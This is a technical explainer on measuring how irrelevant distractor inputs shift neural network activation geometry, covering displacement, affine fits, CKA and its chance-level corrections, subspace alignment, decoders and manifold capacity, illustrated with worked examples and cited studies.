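# How distractor inputs change the geometry of neural network activations

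## What is representational geometry, and what counts as a distractor?

An artificial neural network turns its input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into long lists of numbers and computes its answer from them. Representational geometry treats each list as a point in a space and describes the distances and angles between the points. A distractor is something added to the input that is irrelevant to the task, such as an elephant pasted into a photograph of a living room or a remark about computers placed before a question about Germany. Adding a distractor moves the points and tends to make the network's answers worse. Researchers study this movement largely because they hope it explains the errors.

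### Activation vectors, distances and decoders

A network consists of units in successive layers. A typical unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the layer below by fixed weights, adds them up and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. The activations of all the units in one layer, for one input, form the activation vector. Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues (2024), in *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making*, ran 5,000 pictures through image networks and stored each layer's output as a table with one row per picture and one column per active unit, so each row is an activation vector. A language model has a separate vector in each layer for every token (a word or a piece of one), so researchers have to choose a token position. They often choose the last, because the model predicts the next token from that position.

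*Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) describes the activity of n neurons as a point in an n-dimensional space, and the same description works for artificial units. Two units are enough to illustrate most of the ideas. Suppose that a picture of a cat gives the activations (4, 1), a dog (4, 2) and a car (1, 5). By Pythagoras, the cat is at distance 1 from the dog and 5 from the car. The angle between two vectors, measured at the origin, depends on their directions but not their lengths. It is about 13 degrees for the cat and dog, and about 65 degrees for the cat and car. If a brighter photograph of the cat doubled both activations to (8, 2), the point would move by about 4, but its direction would stay the same.

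A subspace is a flat slice through the origin, such as a line or a plane. In a layer of three units, the points whose third activation is zero form a plane. The line along which only the third unit changes is orthogonal to that plane, meaning at right angles to it. If swapping one target object for another changes only units 1 and 2, and swapping one distractor for another changes only unit 3, then target and distractor vary in orthogonal subspaces, and anything computed from units 1 and 2 alone doesn't depend on which distractor is present. Real subspaces rarely line up with particular units like this, and a tilted plane in this layer would involve all three units.

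A linear decoder is a classifier that reads a property from a weighted sum of unit activations. For the three pictures above, subtracting the second activation from the first gives 3 for the cat, 2 for the dog and −4 for the car, so a rule that labels every positive sum "animal" sorts all three correctly. The decoder projects each point onto an axis and cuts that axis at a threshold, which divides the space with a straight line, or with a flat "hyperplane" when there are many units. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, explain why whether such a flat boundary exists is central to so much of the field. Two groups of points are harder to tell apart if only a curved boundary can separate them. Researchers who study the internals of AI models call these decoders probes. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) caution that a successful probe shows only that a layer contains some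 information. The rest of the network may not use that information, or the probe may have detected something merely correlated with the property.

### Why the geometry belongs to the population

Kriegeskorte and Wei define representational geometry by the distances between every pair of points that a set of inputs produces. A dissimilarity matrix is a table of those distances. For the cat, dog and car, it contains 1, 5 and 4.2. The distances also determine the angles of every triangle formed by the points.

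Single-unit analysis describes each unit separately, for example by its tuning, which is how its activation depends on some property of the input. Population analysis describes the activation vectors of the whole layer together. The tuning of all the units determines the geometry, but Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that the geometry does not determine the tuning. Suppose a layer has two units, and a picture of a cat produces the activations (1, 0) and a picture of a car produces (0, 1). The layer then has one "cat unit" and one "car unit". If we rotate both points 45 degrees counterclockwise around the origin and add 1 to the first activation, the cat moves to about (1.7, 0.7) and the car to about (0.3, 0.7). The first unit now responds to both pictures, more strongly to the cat, and the second responds identically to both, so it doesn't distinguish them. Examined one unit at a time, the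 two layers look very different, but the distance between the points is 1.4 in both, and a linear decoder separates them equally well.

Representational geometry is computed from the responses of individual units, but it is a property of the whole population rather than of any single unit. Rotating, reflecting or shifting the whole set of points does not change the geometry, so researchers can compare two networks that have no units in common, or a network with a brain. However, they cannot tell from the distances alone whether a few selective units carry a distinction or thousands of units share it.

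Single-unit and population analyses also give different results in trained networks. Jaffe and colleagues fitted image networks to the behaviour of people playing a game in which the player reports the direction of a central bird. A linear decoder recovered that direction with 27 percent accuracy from the first layer, close to chance for four directions, and with at least 97 percent accuracy from the fourth. In the next two layers, the average single unit carried less information about the direction, but decoding stayed accurate because the information was spread over more units.

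Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, found a related mismatch in VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. They compared how strongly groups of units responded to a category with how much increasing those units' activity would push the network towards choosing that category. The correlation was only about 0.2 in early layers and 0.5 in late ones, and some groups that responded strongly to a category pushed the classification away from it. A list of which units a distractor excites or suppresses is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on the output.

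### Masks, flankers and irrelevant sentences

Research on neural networks has borrowed two terms for distractors from psychology. A mask is laid over the target, while a flanker is placed beside it. In the classic flanker task, which *A Normative Theory of Decision Making from Multiple Stimuli* (2026) models mathematically, people report which way a central arrow points while ignoring the arrows on either side. Congruent flankers point the same way as the target and incongruent ones point the opposite way. People are slower or less accurate when the flankers are incongruent. On congruent trials, a decoder could get the target's direction right from the flankers, so Jaffe and colleagues tested their decoder only on incongruent trials.

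What a distractor can disturb depends on how it enters the input. Laying one image over another changes the target's own pixels, so the two are mixed before the first layer computes anything. Ringach (2019), in *The geometry of masking in neural populations*, used this kind of mask in mice, superimposing one striped pattern on another. Lindsay and Miller transparently blended photographs of two objects into "merged" images, and also made "array" images by placing four photographs in a two-by-two grid. Classifiers trained on ordinary photographs to detect one category scored 64.4 percent on merged images and 55.6 percent on arrays, where guessing gives 50 percent. The arrays also held more objects, each of them smaller, so this difference doesn't show that adjacent distractors do more damage than overlaid ones.

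When an object is added to an image without changing the target's pixels, any interference must arise inside the network, where later units combine signals from wider areas of the image. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017) trained networks on isolated handwritten digits, then added objects beside the digit (flankers) without covering it. Accuracy fell when there were more flankers or they were closer to the digit. *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* (2019) also reports that flankers impaired recognition in every network tested, though the effects differed in detail from those in human vision.

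Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, slid a cut-out object across photographs and checked whether a network that locates and labels objects still found the original ones. At a loose standard of agreement, the cut-out altered the original detections at 20.6 percent of its positions. When they kept only the positions where it covered none of the detected objects, it altered detections at 4.5 percent. Occlusion evidently causes much of the damage, but not all of it. *RECAP* (2026) uses a cleaner distractor, an unrelated icon 40 pixels square, placed in a corner where it hides nothing relevant to the question.

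In a third case, the distractor adds tokens. A language model receives its prompt as a sequence of tokens, and an irrelevant sentence lengthens that sequence without changing the wording of the question. Vision-language models also convert pictures into tokens, so an extra picture has the same effect. The original tokens remain, and the distractor can affect them only through attention, the operation that passes information between positions in a transformer.

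Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added irrelevant information to grade-school arithmetic problems and saw accuracy drop sharply. Such results may not fully carry over to images. Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, found that visual distractors lowered accuracy without lengthening the models' written reasoning, whereas earlier work had found that distracting text makes it longer.

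"Irrelevant" also needs a stricter meaning than in ordinary speech. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sorts the text that might precede a question into five kinds and illustrates them with the prompt "The capital of Germany is". It measures how much the preceding text changes the logit of "Berlin", which is the raw score the model gives the word before converting scores into probabilities.

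| Kind of context | Example | Change in the score of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Golden (contains the answer) | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual (asserts a rival answer) | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |
| Related (same relation, other entity) | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant, short | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
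| Random | Calculator. | −0.2 |

Only the last three rows are distractors in the sense used here. The sentence about France does not mention Germany, but it shows the kind of answer wanted, and it helps. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) gives a similar example. A model may complete a sentence about the language people speak in Argentina with "love" or "football", and a preceding sentence about Russian in Russia can steer it back to languages. The longer remark about computers lowers the score of "Berlin" almost as much as the false claim about Munich does. These figures come from a single prompt, so they illustrate the categories but are weak evidence of typical effect sizes.

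### The paired design and its neutral control

In most of the experiments, researchers run the network on each target alone and again with a distractor added, keeping everything else the same. In *Back to the Question*, Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did this with 9,052 multiple-choice questions about pictures. They added zero, one, two, three or five distractor images and kept the question, the relevant picture and the correct answer fixed. For most of their datasets, they also removed any added image that would have been enough by itself to answer the question.

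The pair yields two activation vectors, one clean and one distracted. Subtracting the clean vector from the distracted one gives the displacement, which is how far and in what direction the distractor moved that target's point. Pairing matters because a cat and a car already lie far apart, and comparing clean cats with distracted cars would mix that difference with the distractor's effect. When the distractor adds tokens, the distracted run has more positions than the clean one, so the two runs can only be compared at positions they share. Kukreja and colleagues use the last position of the prompt, which holds the same token in both.

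Even a perfect pair leaves an ambiguity, because a distractor adds irrelevant content and also increases the amount of input, which may do harm by itself. Volokitin and colleagues encountered this problem with their digits. Flankers that resembled the targets generally did more harm, as expected, but letters in ornate fonts did more harm than other digits, probably because the letters contained about twice as many white pixels.

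The remedy is a neutral control, a third run with the same amount of added input but no content. Huynh and colleagues replaced the distractor images with solid black ones of the same dimensions, which kept the number and position of the visual tokens unchanged. Averaged over three models and five datasets, one black image lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points and five lowered it by 3.2, compared with 3.7 and 13.3 for real distractors. So roughly a quarter of the loss with five distractors came from the longer input, and the rest came from the content of the images.

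Neutral text is harder to find. The random word "Calculator" in the table is shorter than the sentences around it, so its small effect could be due to its content or its length. Random tokens are not fully neutral either, since *Llama See, Llama Do* reports that they slightly lower the correct answer's score in all but one of the models tested.

### Four ways the points can move

Displacements for many targets may or may not form a simple pattern. In an invented example, a layer has three units, and the clean points for four targets, A, B, C and D, form a square. A decoder separates A and B from C and D by whether the second activation exceeds 2.

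| Target | Clean | Shift | Shrinkage | Rotation | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 3, 0) | (1.5, 1.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 3, 1) |
| B | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 3, 0) | (2.5, 1.5, 0) | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| C | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 5, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (3, 1, 2) | (2, 3, 2) |
| D | (1, 3, 0) | (1, 5, 0) | (1.5, 2.5, 0) | (1, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 1) |

In a shift, every point moves by the same vector, so the distances between points stay the same. The decoder still fails because the second unit's activation now exceeds 2 for all four points, but raising the threshold to 4 fixes it. A shift along the first or third unit would not have affected the decoder.

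Shrinkage moves the points towards their common centre. Here the decoder still sorts all four correctly, but the square is half as wide and each point is half as far from the threshold, so a smaller disturbance can push a point across it.

Rotation tips the square upright into the third dimension. The distances are again unchanged. The network still has the information, and a new decoder that used the third unit would make no errors. The old decoder does not use that unit, and it puts all four targets in one group because their second activations are now equal.

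Scatter is the remaining change, in which each target moves in its own way. A's movement doesn't help predict B's, and no single correction restores the square.

Real changes can combine several of these. For instance, Ringach's masked patterns shifted, shrank and rotated the responses of mouse visual cortex at the same time.

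## How is a change in representational geometry measured?

Researchers compare clean and distracted activations using two tables. For N targets and a layer of n units, the clean table X and the distracted table Y each have one row per target and one column per unit. Row i of X is xᵢ, the clean activation vector of target i, and row i of Y is yᵢ, its distracted vector. Every measure of the change from X to Y responds to some changes and ignores others. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (Lange, Kwok et al., 2022) treats this as an explicit design choice. For instance, a distance between two representations can be zero when one is a shifted, scaled, rotated or affinely transformed copy of the other. The choice matters for distractors because a shift that one measure ignores may be enough to make the next layer fail.

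### Displacement, mean shift and the affine fit

In this notation, the displacement of target i is dᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢ. The mean shift m is the average of the N displacements, and it tells us whether the targets moved together. A useful summary is the share of the movement that is common to all targets:

share = ‖m‖² / average of ‖dᵢ‖²

Here ‖m‖ is the length of m. The share is 1 if every target moved identically and about 1/N if the displacements are unrelated. For the invented square of targets A, B, C and D, it is 1 for the shift and 0.31 for the scatter, which is close to the chance value of 0.25. It is 0 for the shrinkage because movements towards a common centre cancel out, so a low share can also come from an orderly change.

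Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, computed displacements for about 1,000 words in language models by comparing each word's activation vector in a neutral prompt with its vector in prompts that drew attention to, for example, its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. These prompts are not distractors, but the same statistics apply to displacements caused by distractors. The direction along which the displacements varied most accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of their variance, and the paper concludes that no single vector captures the movement.

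We can learn little from that figure about a common shift, because variance is normally computed after subtracting the mean. The other statistic, the squared angle between a word's displacement and the average direction, is more informative. It averaged 0.43 to 0.75 square radians, a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be about 90 degrees from any fixed direction. So a good part of the movement seems to have been common to the words, and a good part specific to each word.

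An affine fit asks whether one rule predicts the movement of every target. The rule is ŷ = Ax + b, where the matrix A can rotate, stretch or shrink and the vector b adds a fixed shift. Researchers choose A and b to minimise the squared error on some of the targets and then test the rule on the others. A suitable score, summed over the held-out targets, is

R² = 1 − Σ‖yᵢ − ŷᵢ‖² / Σ‖yᵢ − xᵢ − m‖²

where m comes from the training targets. The score is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 if the rule does no better than adding the mean shift. The more usual denominator, the variance of the distracted vectors, makes the test too easy. Distracted vectors tend to resemble their clean versions, so a rule that predicted no change at all could score well.

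In the square example, we need the held-out point D to distinguish the rotation from the scatter. An affine map can fit A, B and C exactly in all four cases, because three points that aren't on one line don't constrain the map enough to cause an error. Affine maps turn parallelograms into parallelograms, so the predicted position of D is A + C − B, calculated from the target positions of A, B and C. This gives the correct position for the rotation, (1, 1, 2), but gives (0, 6, 3) for the scatter, where the true position is (0, 1, 1).

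Fitting a more restricted map can show what kind of change occurred. If adding b alone predicts the held-out targets as well as the full map does, the change is a shift. Procrustes analysis allows only a rotation or reflection, usually after subtracting each table's mean. These restricted maps also need fewer targets, because a shift has n parameters and a rotation has n(n − 1)/2, while a full affine map has n² + n.

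### Distances, cosines and a worked example

A dissimilarity matrix contains the distance ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ between the activations for each pair of targets. Comparing the matrices computed with and without distractors shows whether the same targets remain close together or far apart. N targets form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the 1,000 test images in *Individual differences among deep neural network models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2020) gave 499,500 distances for each layer.

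Researchers usually summarise the comparison with a correlation. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, use Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each distance by its rank before correlating the two lists. If there are P pairs, no ties, and δ is the difference between a pair's two ranks, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σδ² / (P(P² − 1))

The result is 1 whenever the order of the distances is unchanged, so it doesn't detect uniform shrinkage, such as every distance halving. The ratio of the average distance with distractors to the average distance without them does detect it, so it makes sense to report both.

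Many dissimilarity matrices contain cosine distances instead. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors. That cosine is the vectors' inner product (the sum, over all units, of the product of each unit's two activations) divided by the product of their lengths. Unlike Euclidean distance, cosine distance depends on where the two points are relative to the origin, so it can change when both points shift by the same vector.

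Suppose a layer has two units with activations x and y. Target A gives (1, 0), target B gives (0, 1), and a distractor adds 2 to both activations.

| | Clean | With the distractor |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (3, 2) and (2, 3) |
| Euclidean distance | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Cosine | 0 | 0.92 |
| Angle at the origin | 90° | 23° |
| x − y for A and for B | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |
| Is x above 0.5? | A yes, B no | A yes, B yes |

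The two targets are exactly as far apart as before the distractor, although the cosine alone could suggest that they have become almost indistinguishable. A decoder that uses x − y still separates them, because the shift adds 2 to both x and y. The decoder that tests whether x exceeds 0.5 fails. Euclidean distance does not reveal this failure, and the cosine exaggerates it, since the decoder needs only a new threshold of 2.5.

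Correlation distance is a close relative of cosine distance. It first subtracts from each vector the average of its own activations, so it ignores a shift that is equal in every unit, like the one above. A shift of (2, 0) would change the correlation between A and B from −1 to +1. (With only two units a correlation can take no other values, so the example is extreme.)

Mehrer and colleagues reduced this dependence on the origin by subtracting the average activation vector over all test images before computing cosine or correlation distances. In a distractor experiment, we would subtract the clean average from the clean vectors and the distracted average from the distracted ones. In the example, the centered vectors are then (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) in both conditions, so the cosines are equal. The subtraction also discards the mean shift, so researchers have to report it separately.

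### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, gives a single number for how similar two representations are. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing different networks, and it works equally well for clean and distracted activations. The first step is to subtract from each column of X and Y its average over targets, which *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes as removing the influence of mean offsets. The second is to compute the inner product of every pair of targets. These form the matrices K = XXᵀ for the clean activations and L = YYᵀ for the distracted ones. CKA then multiplies matching entries of K and L, adds up the products and divides by the sizes of both matrices:

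CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices when each is written out as one long list of numbers. An equivalent formula is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It uses matrices whose rows and columns correspond to units instead of targets, so it is quicker to compute when there are fewer units than targets.

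This version of CKA, with plain inner products, is called linear CKA and runs from 0 to 1. It isn't affected by a common shift, a rotation or a uniform change of scale, so it equals 1 for three of the four changes to the square. It drops to 0.46 for the scatter. Stretching in one direction can also change it. Kornblith and colleagues decided that a similarity measure shouldn't be unaffected by every invertible linear map, including stretching, even though the next layer could undo any such map by changing its weights. They decided this partly because networks trained from different starting points have similar directions of large variance, so the relative scale of directions seems to carry meaning. The argument for ignoring such maps is even weaker for distractors, since a trained network's next layer keeps its weights when a distractor appears.

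CKA can fall without anything becoming harder to decode. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) cites work showing that moving only some of the points can change CKA without changing what the network does. In the square, if a distractor adds 10 to the second activation of C and D but leaves A and B where they were, the gap between the two groups grows from 2 to 12. This makes the groups easier for a decoder to separate, but CKA falls from 1 to 0.73.

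### Subspaces and the number of dimensions

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The first k directions span a k-dimensional subspace that captures the most variance. Applying this to two sets of activation vectors gives two subspaces, and principal angles describe how they are oriented relative to each other. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a line in one subspace and a line in the other. The second is the smallest angle between lines perpendicular to those already chosen, and this continues until there are k angles.

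To compute them, researchers put the k directions of one subspace into the columns of a matrix U and those of the other into V, each with length 1. The singular values of UᵀV (standard software returns them) are the cosines of the principal angles θ₁ to θₖ. The subspace alignment is their average:

alignment = (cos θ₁ + … + cos θₖ) / k

Comparing the clean targets' subspace with the distracted targets' subspace shows whether the distractor has moved the representation into new dimensions. Studies of the flanker task use the score to compare the subspace in which targets vary with the one in which distractors vary, which shows whether the network represents the two in separate subspaces. For the rotated square, the clean points vary along units 1 and 2 and the distracted points along units 1 and 3, so the principal angles are 0 and 90 degrees and the alignment is 0.5. Hu and colleagues instead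 take the square root of the summed squared angles, which is a distance and is 0 for identical subspaces.

The alignment expected by chance depends on the dimension of the subspaces and the size of the layer. Two planes in a three-unit layer always share at least a line, so their alignment can't fall below 0.5. For two randomly oriented k-dimensional subspaces in a layer of n units, the squared cosines average k/n, so the expected alignment is at most √(k/n). This limit is about 0.1 for 10-dimensional subspaces in a layer of 1,000 units, and 0.5 for 100-dimensional subspaces in a layer of 400 units. An alignment of 0.4 would be far above chance in the first case but could easily occur by chance in the second.

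The participation ratio estimates how many dimensions the points occupy. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the ratio is

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The participation ratio equals 2 when two components have equal variance and the rest have none, and it approaches 1 as one component comes to dominate. The clean square has a ratio of 2. The scattered points occupy three dimensions, but very unevenly, so their ratio is 1.9. The most disorderly of the four changes therefore barely affects the measure, because it counts directions without recording which target lies where. Kriegeskorte and Wei instead plot the share of variance explained by each component, which keeps more detail than a single number.

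### Decoders tested under distraction

A linear decoder computes w·x + c, where w holds its weights and c sets its threshold, and the sign of the result gives the label. Researchers test whether a distractor would disrupt this readout by training the decoder on clean activations and measuring the percentage of held-out targets it labels correctly from distracted ones. A displacement dᵢ changes the decoder's result by w·dᵢ, so only movement along w affects the result. In the worked example, the mean shift is (2, 2). This changes the result by 2 − 2 = 0 for the decoder x − y, which has weights (1, −1), and by 2 for the decoder that reads x alone, which has weights (1, 0).

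The length of a displacement therefore does not reliably predict its effect. In a layer of 1,000 units, a displacement in a random direction typically has only about 3 percent of its length along any particular w. A long displacement can thus leave the answer unchanged, while a much shorter one along w can reverse it.

Training a second decoder on the distracted activations helps to show why the clean-trained decoder fails. If the second decoder succeeds, the information is still in the layer, but recovering it takes a different linear readout. If both decoders fail on held-out targets, a linear readout can no longer recover the information, at least from that amount of training data. Retraining can compensate for any invertible affine map x → Ax + b, because the decoder's weights can adjust for A and its threshold for b. This guarantees only that the map preserves any separating boundary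 that existed before, not that training will find an equally good one. Practical training methods often penalise large weights, so they may do worse after a distractor has reduced the spread of activations along the direction that separates the classes.

In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) trained a decoder to tell clean activations of an image from perturbed ones. They used its error rate on held-out data to measure overlap, scaled so that 1 meant complete overlap and 0 meant complete separation. Low overlap means that the perturbation is detectable in the layer, but the target may be no harder to decode, as the shifted points in the worked example show.

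### Manifold radius, dimension and capacity

So far each target has had one distracted vector, but a target that appears with many different distractors produces a cloud of vectors, which researchers call a manifold. To label the target correctly whatever the distractor, a linear decoder must put the whole cloud on one side of its boundary.

*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) derives how many clouds a layer can separate. If P clouds in a layer of n units are each labelled + or − at random, the capacity α is the largest ratio P/n at which some boundary almost always separates the + clouds from the − clouds. The capacity for real clouds falls between two limits. For single points it is 2, so a layer of 1,000 units can separate about 2,000 of them. For clouds that each fill an unbounded, flat D-dimensional subspace, it is 2/(1 + 2D),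 so with D = 10 the same layer can separate only about 95 clouds.

Their formula for the capacity (with no safety margin around the boundary) is

1/α = average over random T of the smallest ‖V − T‖², with V·S ≥ 0 for every point S of the cloud

T is a vector of random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and it represents the constraints that all the other clouds impose on the decoder. V is the nearest vector to T that puts this whole cloud on the correct side. Larger clouds need larger corrections, which raises 1/α and lowers the capacity. For a single point, V and T are just numbers and the condition is V ≥ 0. The correction is zero when T is positive, which happens half the time, and T² otherwise. Its average is therefore 1/2, which gives a capacity of 2, the expected value for points.

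For each T, one point in the cloud, or in the space its points enclose, determines the correction. Chung and colleagues call it the anchor point. The manifold radius is the typical distance of the anchor points from the cloud's centre, relative to the centre's distance from the origin. The manifold dimension measures how many directions the anchor points spread in. If s is the anchor point measured from the centre and t is the part of T that lies in the cloud's own directions, the squared radius is the average of ‖s‖² and the dimension is the average of (t·s/‖s‖)². Both definitions give weight to the parts of the cloud that are hard for a decoder to classify, so they can differ a lot from the ordinary variance and the participation ratio. The theory assumes that the clouds are randomly oriented. Clouds with correlated centres are harder to separate than the theory predicts for clouds with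 uncorrelated centres.

Dapello and colleagues applied these measures to image classifiers under adversarial perturbations, which are tiny pixel changes calculated to fool the network. They multiplied the radius by the square root of the dimension to get a "width". As the perturbations grew stronger, the clouds for object categories widened fastest in a standard network and slowest in one trained to resist such attacks. Capacity in the layer before the output also tracked accuracy across networks and attack strengths. The same procedure can be applied unchanged to distractors, although adversarial perturbations are not distractors themselves.

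### What each measure ignores

| Measure | Ignores | Responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | Movements that cancel out, such as shrinkage towards the centre | A shift common to all targets |
| Error of an affine fit on held-out targets | Any affine map | Scatter and curved distortions |
| Euclidean distances | Common shift, rotation, reflection | Shrinkage, stretching, scatter |
| Rank correlation of Euclidean distances | The same, plus any change that keeps the order of the distances | Changes in which pairs are closest |
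| Cosine distances | Rotation about the origin, changes in a vector's length | Common shift, changes of direction |
| Linear CKA | Common shift, rotation, uniform scaling | Uneven stretching, scatter |
| Subspace alignment | Common shift, rearrangement within the subspace | Movement into new dimensions |
| Participation ratio | Common shift, rotation, uniform scaling, which target is where | Variance spreading over more or fewer directions |
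| Clean-trained decoder | Movement parallel to its boundary | Movement across its boundary |
| Retrained decoder | Any invertible affine map | Loss of linear separability |
| Manifold capacity | Rotation about the origin, uniform scaling | Clouds that grow or spread in more directions |

The capacity row assumes boundaries through the origin, so a common shift does change the result unless researchers subtract the overall mean first.

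The measures in the table can also be combined to identify the type of change. If CKA is high but a decoder trained on clean activations fails, this suggests a shift or rotation, and the mean shift and subspace alignment can distinguish the two. If the affine fit fails on held-out targets but a retrained decoder still works, the points have scattered without crossing between categories.

### Chance similarity and its corrections

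CKA can be high for representations that have nothing in common. Murphy and colleagues quote an approximation for tables filled with independent random numbers. When both tables have n units and N targets, it simplifies to

expected CKA ≈ n / (n + N + 1)

For 1,024 units and 1,024 targets, this gives a chance level of 0.50, and for 4,096 units and 500 targets it gives 0.89. Real activations vary along fewer directions than there are units, so their chance level is lower. It follows from the definitions that if we randomly shuffle which distracted vector belongs to which target, the average CKA is exactly √(PR_clean × PR_distracted) / (N − 1), where PR is the participation ratio over the same N targets. A layer with a participation ratio of 50 in both conditions has a chance level of about 0.1 with 500 targets. A distractor that spreads the activations over more dimensions therefore raises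 the chance level.

Assigning the scattered square's four distracted vectors to their correct targets gives a CKA of 0.46. This is the lowest score any assignment can give, even though it looks like partial preservation. Because of the square's symmetry, the 24 possible assignments give only three different scores: 0.46, 0.67 and 0.82.

The bias comes from the diagonals of K and L, where each target's inner product with itself is always positive. The unbiased estimator sets both diagonals to zero and corrects for the centring. In the form that Hu and colleagues use, the sum in the numerator of CKA becomes

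HSIC = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (ΣK)(ΣL) / ((N − 1)(N − 2)) − 2 Σ kᵢlᵢ / (N − 2)] / (N(N − 3))

where ΣK is the sum of all entries of K, kᵢ is the sum of its row i, and ΣL and lᵢ are the same for L. (HSIC stands for Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion.) The same formula replaces both sums in the denominator, with K or L paired with itself. The result is often called debiased CKA, and it can be negative. For the three assignments above it gives −0.92, 0.11 and 0.80, which average to zero. Removing the bias evidently doesn't remove the noise, and no score based on four targets means much.

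Murphy and colleagues showed that the problem affects real conclusions. They compared two image networks with brain scans of people viewing the same pictures. Ordinary CKA rose through the networks' layers almost as much when they shuffled the brain data, so that the responses no longer matched the pictures, as when they left it intact. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the matched data.

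Shuffling works as a baseline for any of the scores that compare matched tables. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn it into a general procedure. They shuffle the rows of one table many times, recompute the score each time, and ask how often chance does as well as the real pairing. With R shuffles the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (R + 1)

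The correction also rescales the score so that everything below a chosen chance threshold is 0 and perfect similarity is still 1. A well-known earlier result was that networks become more alike as they get larger, even when some process images and others text. After the correction, most of that trend disappeared for CKA and similar measures. It remained for agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours. The chance level for that measure is much lower, k/(N − 1) for k neighbours and N inputs, and does not depend on the number of units.

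Their second warning is about computing a score for every layer, or every pair of layers, and reporting the highest, as researchers often do. Even when all the scores are due to chance, the highest is larger than a typical one, and it grows with the number of layers searched. The same problem affects a search for the layer in which a distractor causes the largest change. The remedy is to repeat the entire search on each shuffled dataset and compare the maximum from the real data with the maxima from the shuffled data.

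In the paired design, a shuffling test is easy to pass. It shows only that the activations for a cat picture with a distractor resemble those for the clean cat picture more than those for a random clean picture, which will nearly always be true. It is usually more informative to compare the distractor's score with the score for a neutral control, such as a black image. If the real distractor and the black image both give a CKA of 0.9, the change has little to do with the distractor's content.

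### Too few units, targets or networks

Recording only some units can make one kind of change look like another. If we recorded only units 1 and 2 for the rotated square, A and D would both be at (1, 1), and B and C would both be at (3, 1). The square would seem to have collapsed into a line, although all its distances are intact. Researchers can usually record every unit in an artificial network, so this matters most for brain recordings and for analyses restricted to "selective" units. Squared distances from a random sample of units are correct on average once we scale them for the number of units sampled, but distances from the units that respond most strongly to the target may be biased. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) cites evidence that sampling few neurons also distorts CKA.

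Affine fits give misleading results more easily than any other measure here. A full map for a layer of 512 units has 262,656 parameters, or 513 per predicted unit. With 513 targets or fewer, it will normally fit the training data perfectly, whatever the distractor did. Relatedly, Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same score to every representation with at least as many independent dimensions as there are examples. Retrained decoders have this weakness too. Any labelling of up to n points in general position is linearly separable in a layer of n units, so a decoder can reach perfect accuracy on the training targets regardless of the distractor's effect.

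Testing the map on held-out targets reveals such overfitting, provided that all versions of a target are in the same half of the data. If the same cat appears with five distractors and those five versions are split between the halves, the test will partly measure memory for that cat. Fitting the map to a few dozen principal components rather than all the units also helps, as long as those components are chosen from the training targets alone. Testing whether a map fitted with one distractor also predicts the effect of another requires held-out distractors.

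Results from one network may not hold for another, even when the two differ only in their initial random weights. Mehrer and colleagues trained ten copies of an image classifier from different initial weights. The copies had similar accuracies, between 84.4 and 85.9 percent, but in the final layer, the correlation distances of one copy explained on average only 44 percent of the variance in those of another. Euclidean distances explained 74 percent. Mehrer and colleagues recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment and testing several. A paired comparison within one network avoids the problem of matching units across networks, but a claim about how distractors affect networks of a given kind still requires testing more than one.

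### What recent evaluations of the measures found

Wu and colleagues used 35 image networks to test whether four similarity measures score networks from the same family as more similar than networks from different families. They expressed the separation as d′, the difference between the average same-family and different-family scores divided by their typical spread. Rank-correlated dissimilarity matrices separated the families best, with a d′ of 3.95, followed by a method that matches individual units across networks (3.59), Procrustes (3.03) and unrestricted linear maps (2.02). Mappings with more freedom to adjust one representation to fit another separated the families less well.

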